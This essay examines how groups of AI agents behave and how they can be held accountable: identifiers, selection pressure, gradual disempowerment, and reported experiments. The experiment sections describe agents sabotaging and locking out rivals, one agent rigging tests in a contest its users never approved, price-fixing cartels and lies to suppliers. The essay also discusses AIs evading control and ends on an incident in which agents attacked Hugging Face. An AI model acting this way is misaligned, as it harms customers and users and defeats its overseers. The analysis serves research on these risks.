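Both schemes need *agent identifiers*, which let others check which agent, or whose agent, they are dealing with. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure* describes how a government could issue such identifiers centrally and leave much of the enforcement to the agents. They could refuse to deal with any agent that has no identifier or has a history of bad behaviour. (This assumes that the history stays with the same operator, which is difficult to ensure.)

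In Arbel and colleagues' version, each A-corp has a pair of keys. Its agents sign messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which is in a national registry. A check takes a fraction of a second, and web browsers already make billions of similar ones every day to confirm that sites are genuine.

The registry could also list what each agent may do. One agent might be authorized to make deals of up to $10,000 in one market until the end of the year. If it tried to sign for $12,000, the registry check would fail. The seller would not normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could.

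Customers who want to be able to sue will demand identifiers even if no law requires them, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to demand one. Money launderers and some honest businesses would also rather not know who is behind an agent. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to show credentials when they do anything economically significant, and to require businesses to verify those credentials. A business that failed to verify them might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

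Identifiers work best for acts that need the other side's consent. A brake manufacturer can refuse an unsigned order, but an agent can log in to a router that has a default password without identifying itself. Under the A-corp proposal, an act without the digital certificate is not legally the company's act, so an agent could escape attribution by omitting it. To trace the break-in at the defence contractor, investigators would need other evidence, such as a cloud provider's records of which company paid for the computing. The law would also have to make that company liable for unsigned acts.

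### Whom present rules name

Existing AI rules give organisations duties defined in terms of a model, a system or a use. They don't make AI agents themselves answer for anything.

| Rules | Who has duties | What the duties concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | AI systems, depending on how risky their use is, and general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control |
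| Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI (voluntary) | Organisations that build or use agents | What agents can reach, who approves their actions, and who is accountable |

Under the EU AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. If the bicycle distributor rents its agents from a software firm, the software firm is the provider and the distributor is the deployer. The firm that trained the underlying model has separate duties as a provider of a general-purpose model.

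The Act has no special category for agents. The distributor has few duties under it for an agent that orders brakes, but one that screens job applicants would count as high-risk. The distributor would then have to keep that agent's logs for at least six months and appoint competent people to oversee it. These high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027.

California's law raises but doesn't settle the question of thick identification. Arbel and colleagues point out that it refers to a model evading control but doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion when the model runs as millions of instances that start their own subagents.

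Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, comes closest to treating individual agents as units. It recommends limiting each agent's tools and access, deciding when a human must approve an action, and giving each agent an identity tied to whoever supervises it. The organisation stays accountable. But if the distributor's agents and the brake manufacturer's agents cause harm together and have no legal tie, each firm can follow these rules for its own agents while nobody is responsible for the group.

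## The case that competition among AI systems will work against humans

Even if all firms follow such rules, they will still copy the agents that win the most business. People who see competition as the hazard expect this copying to move the population of agents away from human interests, even when every agent starts out well behaved and no single replacement breaks a law.

One argument for this view is about which agents firms copy, a second is about automated companies that come to trade mainly with one another, and a third is about why businesses and governments serve people in the first place. A reply that refutes one may not refute the others.

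### Natural selection among AI agents

Natural selection doesn't require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets all of them.

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. A bank, an army and the bicycle distributor want different things from their agents and will adapt them accordingly.
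- **Inheritance.** New individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers copy and modify existing models, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse data and methods that worked before.
- **Differential success.** Some variants spread faster than others. Firms run more copies of an agent that earns them money, and they imitate their rivals' best ones.

These conditions guarantee selection but don't determine which traits it favours. Being useful helps an agent spread, but so does merely seeming useful. An agent deeply embedded in a company's daily work is hard to switch off, so it is more likely to survive. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that one instructed "don't break the law" can do, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. Hendrycks calls such traits *selfish*, meaning that they help an agent spread at others' expense.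 An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending to be, as a cuckoo is when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how fast a trait spreads. If copies inherit the trait exactly, then from one generation to the next

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

where z is the trait and w is the number of copies an agent leaves. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose 1% of agents have the weaker instruction about the law and leave 5% more copies than the rest. In the first generation, their share rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. But they make up half the population after about 94 generations, which is nearly eight years if firms replace their agents monthly and three months if they do so daily.

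Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people. AIs would have reason to return people's favours only while people have something to offer. Animals help relatives because they share genes, but AIs will resemble one another far more than they resemble us. Groups whose members help one another can outcompete other groups, but once people slow a group down, a group made up entirely of AIs may do better. He also doesn't want to rely on intelligent AIs discovering morality, because that would protect people only if moral truths exist and are good for people, and the AIs act on them.

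Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and compares IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves and played better, but their makers understood them less well. The comparison shows that developers will give up some understanding of their systems for better performance, but it doesn't show that selfish behaviour spreads.

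The economics blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) objected that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although biology and economics have many. It reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

### A market that ends up making only machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives the formal model in which faster-multiplying machines end human consumption. The machines work for firms that people own rather than competing with people, and people decide how much of a limited electricity supply each machine gets. A machine's software turns the first *h* units the machine produces into new machines with the same software, and the rest into consumer goods. Each machine must replace itself to keep production going, so the best software has *h* = 1.

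Suppose a copying error produces some machines with h slightly above 1. If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine has, nobody will pay for the faulty ones. Firms then have no reason to give them the electricity to make more machines, and the faulty machines disappear.

Ely and Szentes then let buyers see only a rough measure of how many machines each machine has made, which is off by up to *a* in either direction. A reading above 1 + a proves that the software is faulty. Even if buyers then scrap all the copies that machine made, each faulty machine still leaves on average

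h × G(1 + a − h)

copies, where G(x) is the probability that the measurement error is no greater than x. The fault spreads if this number is above 1.

Take errors of up to 0.1, with small errors likelier than large ones (a triangular distribution).

| Extra machines the software makes | Chance that buyers notice | Copies left on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 | The fault dies out |
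| 1% | 0.5% | 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 | The fault spreads |

As a fault gets smaller, the chance of noticing it shrinks faster than the advantage it brings. Buyers who measured ten times more precisely would also stop the 1% fault, but not a 0.01% fault. Ely and Szentes prove that any imperfection in what buyers can see is enough to make human consumption collapse.

The proof doesn't show how long this takes. With the more precise measurements, the 0.01% fault would need about 280,000 generations to spread from one machine in a million to half of them. The model also leaves out regulators, courts and developers who could replace faulty software with a clean copy. Its most useful lesson is that inspectors who reliably catch large faults may still let small ones accumulate, which is a narrower claim than its conclusion.

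### Companies that trade with one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, focuses on companies rather than agents in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells the following story.

1. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that analyses a company's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
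2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the others adopt the software as well.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of these companies develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management assistant. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous payments.
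5. Banks run by people are too slow for the web, so it switches to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that would have shown them what the companies were doing.
6. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it very hard to prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them.
7. People eventually realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the web for basic needs and can't stop it. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

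Critch compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the wanderer catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In another version of his story, software replaces engineers before managers, and the ending is the same. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may not be enough, and that reducing the pressure to compete matters too.

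The early steps in Critch's story are ordinary business decisions. The later move from cheap goods to exhausted farmland depends on companies having AIs with goals that their owners never chose. Critch supposes that training for productive business practices has left these AIs with opaque objectives. Competition explains why companies would adopt such software before anyone understood it, but not why the objectives would be bad for people.

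### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that doesn't depend on AIs having bad goals. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people, though imperfectly, because they depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies grow coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they work. Governments need taxpayers, as well as willing soldiers and officials. Cultures need people to spread them, which limits even harmful ideologies, because an ideology can't spread if it destroys all its followers.

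AI could end the dependence of companies and governments on people while doing exactly what its users ask. A company might replace its staff because its rivals have done so, and a government might automate its army because other governments have. People could still vote and boycott products, but a government that is funded by taxes from AI companies and relies on automated police would lose little by ignoring them.

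The closest existing comparison is the *rentier state*, which gets its money from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments become less responsive to people when they need them less. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the effect isn't inevitable. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and no country has yet managed without both.

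Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live better than today while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

One institution can't easily make up for the failure of another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can again afford what they need, but they now rely on the government for income, and it no longer needs them because it can tax AI profits instead of their wages.

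*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The transition itself could interrupt that progress. For example, if mass unemployment caused unrest that halted data centre construction, companies would need human workers for longer. But the delay would protect people permanently only if they used it to change the incentives.

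### People do the selecting

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that this need not make AIs selfish. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, but breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. The important question for the two philosophers is who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw.

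Competition can even reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because customers, regulators and courts punish failures. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failings at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy.

However, breeders get the traits they select for, and some have bred dogs to fight. Customers may likewise choose a ruthless AI agent if it harms only strangers. Plane crashes are different because they are hard to miss and kill the airline's own customers.

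People can also select only for traits they can observe. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road. An AI that recognised a test could pass it in the same way. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already need to be selfish to hide its selfishness. For natural selection to produce such an AI, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

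In the Ely and Szentes model, people choose which machines to buy and power, and small faults spread anyway. But real developers can also correct a fault in the AI model they copy, so the result supports Hendrycks's argument only where they fail to do this.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could become as dangerous as Hendrycks fears if they escaped human control over their copying and competed for money and computing power. They compare such AIs to domestic animals that go feral. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long people will keep control. People lose some of it whenever they let AI systems build their own successors or choose which agents to copy. Boudry and Friederich expect very capable AIs to plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection, but this helps people only if the plans take human interests into account.

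### Owners can spend the profits on people

If an automated company's AI managers faithfully serve its human shareholders, the company can negotiate as fast as its rivals and then pay out its profits, which the shareholders can spend on food, housing or charity. This is a serious objection to Critch's story, because it means that competition alone doesn't make the production web lethal. The AI managers would also have to stop serving the companies' owners.

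Paying out profits slows a company's growth. Suppose two equally large companies each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays half of its earnings to its owners, and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the first has grown about 11-fold and the second about 117-fold, so the first holds only 9% of their combined capital. Its owners are far richer than before but have much less influence. They could reinvest more and spend later, but people would then benefit less in the meantime.

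Owners also need someone to enforce their claims. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, so the example is better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they could become poor. People who live on wages and own no shares would start in a weaker position.

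### Governments can tax or ban the winning strategy

Selection favours whatever succeeds under the current rules, and governments can change those rules. If the penalty for harming people outweighs what an agent gains by it, considerate agents become more successful. Kulveit and colleagues list possible measures, including progressive taxes on revenue from AI, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and limits on what AIs may own. Hendrycks also wants regulation like that of aviation, and notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. He points out that rival countries have agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

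In one version of Critch's story, governments demand detailed reports from the production web. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract its companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. A single world authority could stop countries from competing to offer looser rules, but it would bring the dangers of any single controller.

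Such rules also depend on governments wanting to make them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments become less likely to want them as they need their citizens less, so a tax or a limit would be easier to pass before AI does most of the work than after.

### What the view predicts

A vague prediction of drift can survive any evidence, because if agents behave well today, the drift may simply not have started. A testable version has to state when it should occur. Take a population of agents in which:

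- the agents differ in how much weight they give to human interests, and their copies inherit this weight;
- operators make more copies of the agents that win the most customers or resources;
- giving weight to human interests makes an agent less successful;
- inspections, rewards and penalties do not make up for this disadvantage.

The average weight should then fall over generations, even if it starts high and nobody wants it to fall. It should fall faster when the disadvantage is larger, and should not fall this way if operators copy agents at random. If the weight falls only when someone deliberately builds ruthless agents, or if considerate agents win customers because people trust them, competition is not the hazard that the view claims.

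The separate arguments also make predictions of their own.

| Argument | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Agents with weaker constraints become more common, even when developers try to remove them | Agents with strong constraints hold their own through many rounds of open competition |
| Ely and Szentes' model | Small faults that help software spread accumulate, while inspectors catch the large ones | Routine inspection and correction keep small faults rare |
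| Production web | Automated companies sell more and more to one another, and replacing any one of them changes little | Companies automate fully, but consumers and owners still determine what they make |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments and businesses respond less to people as they need human work less, even if every AI obeys | Labour's share of income falls sharply, but people keep their influence for decades |

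Researchers can test the first two in simulated populations within days. The others concern whole societies, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking figures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A rise in these figures would show that people are delegating more, perhaps gladly. To tell whether people have lost influence, researchers would also have to check whether the decisions still change when people want something different.

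## Do AI agents left together cooperate, fight or collude?

Predictions about how AI agents will change over many generations depend on how the agents behave when they first meet. Anthropic tested that behavior in experiments it published in August 2026. The agents cooperated in some experiments, fought in one and fixed prices in another. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, usually one model per group, so agents from different developers may behave differently.

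### Working together

A group of 45 agents running on the model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 security flaws. The agents all had the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and genuine. A group running on Opus 4.8, a weaker model, found 41.

By Anthropic's figures, the group used 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw, and the separate agents used 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the separate agents searched. Inside the core code, each flaw took about as many tokens to find either way. Communication saved little work there because an agent can search one file without knowing what another agent has found in a different file.

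However, the group did more than repeat the separate agents' search. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found. The group's members also wrote their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such teamwork to beat uncoordinated searching in future.

Cooperation is harder when one agent's work depends on another's. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few made it into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, worked on shared files and still got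 its changes in.

All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether Anthropic told the agents which teams to form, put one of them in charge as chief executive, or left them to organise themselves. This is only weak evidence against building institutions for AI agents, because these agents faced no penalty for ignoring the structure. It is better evidence that using a newer model can improve teamwork more than reorganising the agents can.

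### Fighting over one program

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible jobs. They had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They cut off one another's access to the shared machine, shut down one another's software and disguised their own programs so that rivals would leave them alone.

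Anthropic classed a run as ending by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a way to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it counts only how each run ended. In some runs, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and making peace. A real company might have lost hours of work by then. Anthropic found that more capable models are not reliably more peaceful and can take forceful action sooner.

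A truce can also be bad for the agents' users. In many runs, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest, which none of their users had agreed to, to see which language made the program perform best. The agent using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the task their users had set them.

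These figures don't show how often agents will fight in ordinary use. Anthropic created the conflict by giving the agents incompatible instructions, and the agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. In a well-run company, both conditions should rarely hold at once. But Anthropic took the idea from something it had seen in real use, and two departments of the bicycle distributor could give their agents contradictory orders about the same web shop.

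### The same choice many times over

The fights began because the agents had different goals, but agents can also get in one another's way when they all have the same idea. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects failed in similar ways, even though they could have warned one another about problems.

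The agents' similarity did more damage when they shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they kept requesting a place, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Each agent had a reason to do this. Suppose ten agents share a system that picks requests at random. If each asks once a second, each gets a tenth of the places. An agent that asks 30 times a second while the others ask once gets 30 out of every 39 places, or 77%. If all ten do it, each is back to a tenth, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. People might end up doing the same, but some would be slow to notice the trick or reluctant to use it. Ten copies of one model are likely to find it at about the same time.

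Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing. It says the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate.

### Facts that only one agent knows

A group of agents can know more than any of its members, but only if they tell one another what they know and listen. Psychologists test this in people with *hidden profile* tasks. In a simple invented example, four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of Smith, and each also knows one point in favour of Jones that nobody else knows. Each agent therefore sees Smith ahead two to one, but on all the facts together, Jones is ahead four to two.

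Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 runs per model. The agents discussed each task and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the facts known to all the agents favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence, but most groups failed to pool it.

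This is a problem for anyone who relies on AI systems to check one another. In the electricity grid example, one critic might notice the hidden weakness while the other nineteen see only the plan's good points. If the panel decides by majority vote, it may well ignore the critic that is right. A single credible report should therefore be enough to block a plan, as Drexler's scheme against collusion also requires.

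But a dissenter may also be lying. Anthropic tested how a model handles this by having it make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest sources' reports. With more frequent lies, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

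Making a model more trusting would help it with hidden profiles but also make it easier to fool. People manage this trade-off with institutions that treat different kinds of testimony differently. A court, for example, discounts a witness who has something to gain but still hears a lone witness. Anthropic points out that agents don't have such institutions yet.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

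Agents can also become alike by copying one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's current opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents received no reward for agreeing.

With nearly all of the ten models, the agents' choices followed one formula. Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. An agent then picks the first opinion with probability

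P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group holds the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks that opinion with a probability of about 60%, and the majority tends to stay the same size. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority tends to grow. Below 1, the group drifts back towards an even split.

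Full agreement takes more than this, because an agent still picks the other opinion with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2β)) even when everyone else agrees. Dissent is rare enough for all N agents in a group to agree only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

With most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group De Marzo and colleagues tried. These models are now old, and more capable models generally had higher limits, so current ones can probably agree in even larger groups.

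Researchers disagree about why there is a limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception. Agents recognised a majority of 75 to 25 however long the list of opinions was, but they missed slight majorities more often as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found that models did about equally well at simple counting tasks whatever the length, and concluded that the effect was related to the social setting in the prompt. An easy test would be to show agents in a marketplace a running total instead of a list. If perception is the cause, the limit should disappear.

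*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports De Marzo's warning, made when the study appeared in *Science Advances*, that a group could settle on something harmful in the same way even if every member behaves well on its own. But the agents in the study had no memory, no reward, nothing at stake and no correct answer to find. Models might follow the majority much less when one option is clearly wrong, though the hidden profile results suggest that many would still follow it when the evidence is mixed.

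### Price-fixing among equal sellers

Anthropic's pricing experiment used a standard Bertrand game, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. Three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit.

If the game lasts only one round, competition should push the price down to about 10, because anyone who charges more will lose all their customers to a slightly cheaper rival. If it continues, a cartel can survive. Suppose N sellers agree on a price at which they make a total profit of Π per round, so that each earns Π/N. A seller that charges a penny less gets every customer and earns almost the whole of Π, but only once. The others then drop their prices to 10 for good, and nobody makes a profit again. With δ again as the discount factor, keeping to the agreement is worth

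Π/N + δΠ/N + δ²Π/N + … = Π / (N(1 − δ))

and cheating is worth Π. The cartel is therefore stable if Π / (N(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

A cartel of three sellers is stable only if δ is at least 0.67, and a cartel of eight only if δ is at least 0.875. If δ is the chance of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the members of a cartel of eight must expect at least eight rounds, counting the present one.

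When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", though it had not yet been through one. A simple pricing algorithm usually needs a lot of trial and error to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Without a private channel, the agents watched a public board of prices and matched one another's prices to the penny.

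In theory, a private channel doesn't change the condition for a stable cartel, because nobody can enforce the promises made there and cheating is as profitable as before. But many different prices can be stable, and sellers who can talk find it easier to settle on one. The public board can also help them do this to some extent. It also exposes cheating immediately, so cheating is profitable for less time.

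Matching prices do not prove collusion. Fierce competition would also make prices equal, at about 10, so the relevant measure is how far above 10 they stay. Copies of one model might also choose the same price independently, just as they chose the same title for a story. The agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence of collusion.

### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs a contest between models from different developers. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating prices and dealing with complaints. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' machines in one place. The models can trade and work together, but each is scored on its own. The standard instructions tell a model that only its final bank balance counts, so the contest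 measures how models behave when told to care only about profit.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks that each bought for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, recounts that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a fuller account. The models wrote to one another under human names and knew the others were AIs, but not which ones. They could also write to a "management" address, which answered every message but never stepped in. Opus sold no water the next day and accused Sol of manipulation. Opus then lowered its price to $2.14, and Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty for Opus.

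Matching Sol's price was a very weak punishment. Suppose customers buy from the cheapest machine, and the three machines split sales equally when their prices are equal. For every bottle sold on the street, a seller that keeps to the agreement earns a third of 65 cents, or about 22 cents. A seller that undercuts the others for one day earns 64 cents. If all three then charge $2.14, each earns only a third of a cent less per bottle than under the agreement. The lower price would have to last 127 days to cancel out the gain from one day of cheating. A textbook cartel holds together because its members threaten to give up all their profits if one cheats, which Opus did not do.

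Anthropic's models vary a lot between versions in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors had. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* compared Opus 4.8 with the next model in some of Andon Labs' other business simulations, and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the two models after that.

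| Model | Test | Cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Other business simulations | 4 of 12 runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Other business simulations | 9 of 12 runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Vending-Bench Arena | Proposed or joined one in all 6 games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vending-Bench Arena | None in 4 games |

The last row comes from September 2026, when Opus 5.5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. None of the three colluded, but four games is a small sample. A group that formed a cartel in half of its games would still play four without one about 6% of the time. The more telling result is that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

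Opus 5.5 still lied to a new supplier in one of the runs without competitors. It multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79, then said its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers too. Refusing to join cartels seems to be a fairly specific habit, which a model can have without being truthful in general.

Training probably explains much of the variation. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the lies, threats and cartels of some earlier Claude models to training on business tasks and on withstanding hostile agents. The behaviour became rarer when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that it disappeared, but Andon Labs still found some cartels. Teaching an agent not to be exploited may also teach it to exploit others, but developers can't easily stop teaching it, because a shopping agent that any seller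 can fool is of little use.

### What decides the outcome

In these experiments, the agents' behavior depended most on what they stood to gain from one another. In the search for flaws, one agent's success did not hurt the others, and they cooperated. The agents with incompatible programming jobs could not all succeed, so they fought. The sellers could all earn more if customers paid more, and the customers had no say.

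Being able to communicate made agents cooperate more. They used messages to end many of the fights over the program, but also to set up the cartels. An operator that opens a channel to stop its agents from fighting may therefore be giving them a way to collude. The risk is greatest where the harm falls on someone outside the conversation, such as a customer, or a user whose agent gives up its task in a private settlement.

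Training affects how readily agents follow one another or hold to their own goals. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to follow other agents in the July 2026 incident. Competitive training could instead make agents cling to their goals in a conflict. It is not yet clear that any one kind of training avoids both problems.

### From copies of one model to mixed populations

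Groups built on one model are a realistic test of a company that runs a thousand copies of it, but a poorer guide to a marketplace. Simultaneous failures, such as the flood of job requests, should be less common where agents run on different models and have different instructions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model of agents that influence one another's views. A slight bias in the underlying LLM can become the opinion of the whole group when all the agents are identical, but a group of differing agents may stop at partial agreement, even if some subgroups conform strongly.

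Mixing models does not prevent collusion, however. The three contestants in July came from three developers and did not know each other's identities, yet they agreed on a minimum price. The agreement collapsed at once because one member cheated. That could also have happened among copies of one model, so the collapse does not show that cartels between different models are more fragile.

Many populations of AI agents will also include people, and the proportion of each affects how the group reaches consensus. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents played a game that required them to describe things to one another. Groups in which one member in eight was an AI agent reached a consensus 8% stronger than groups of people alone, because the agents adapted to the way people were already describing things. When the numbers were more even, neither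 side fully adapted to the other, and consensus was weaker. Consensus was strong again in groups that were three-quarters AI, but there the people had adopted the agents' way of describing things. Measuring only how well a group agreed would not show that the people had stopped leading.

### An experiment that could settle more of this

The pricing game is the best place to start, because theory makes exact predictions about it. Researchers could vary four things.

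1. *Who the sellers are.* Some groups would be copies of one model, some would mix models from one developer, and some would mix models from several developers.
2. *What they can see and say.* Sellers would have private messages, or a public price board, or neither.
3. *How many there are.* Groups would have three or eight sellers.
4. *How likely another round is.* The chance would be 50%, 80% or 95%, and the sellers would know it.

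If only the last of these determines δ, no cartel should be stable at 50%. At 80%, three sellers could sustain one but eight could not, and at 95% both groups could. Agents that collude at 50% are not following the textbook calculation. They may just tend to be agreeable, which would make it harder for regulators to break up cartels by making cheating more profitable.

Once prices had settled, the researchers would force one seller to undercut the rest for a single round. Cartel members should respond by cutting their prices for a while and then returning to the old level. Sellers that chose the same price only because they run on the same model would have no reason to do this.

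This makes 54 combinations. Running 120 games for each, as in the fights over the program, would take 6,480 games and estimate the share of games with a cartel to within about nine percentage points for each combination. If mixed groups colluded as often as copies of one model, customers could not count on competition between developers to protect them. If mixed groups colluded much less, a marketplace would have good reason to limit how many of its sellers run on the same model.

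## Does controlling each agent control the group?

Anthropic put its agents together to see what they would do. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found one another, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran all of these agents and could have switched off any of them, so the incident is a good test of the different units of control.

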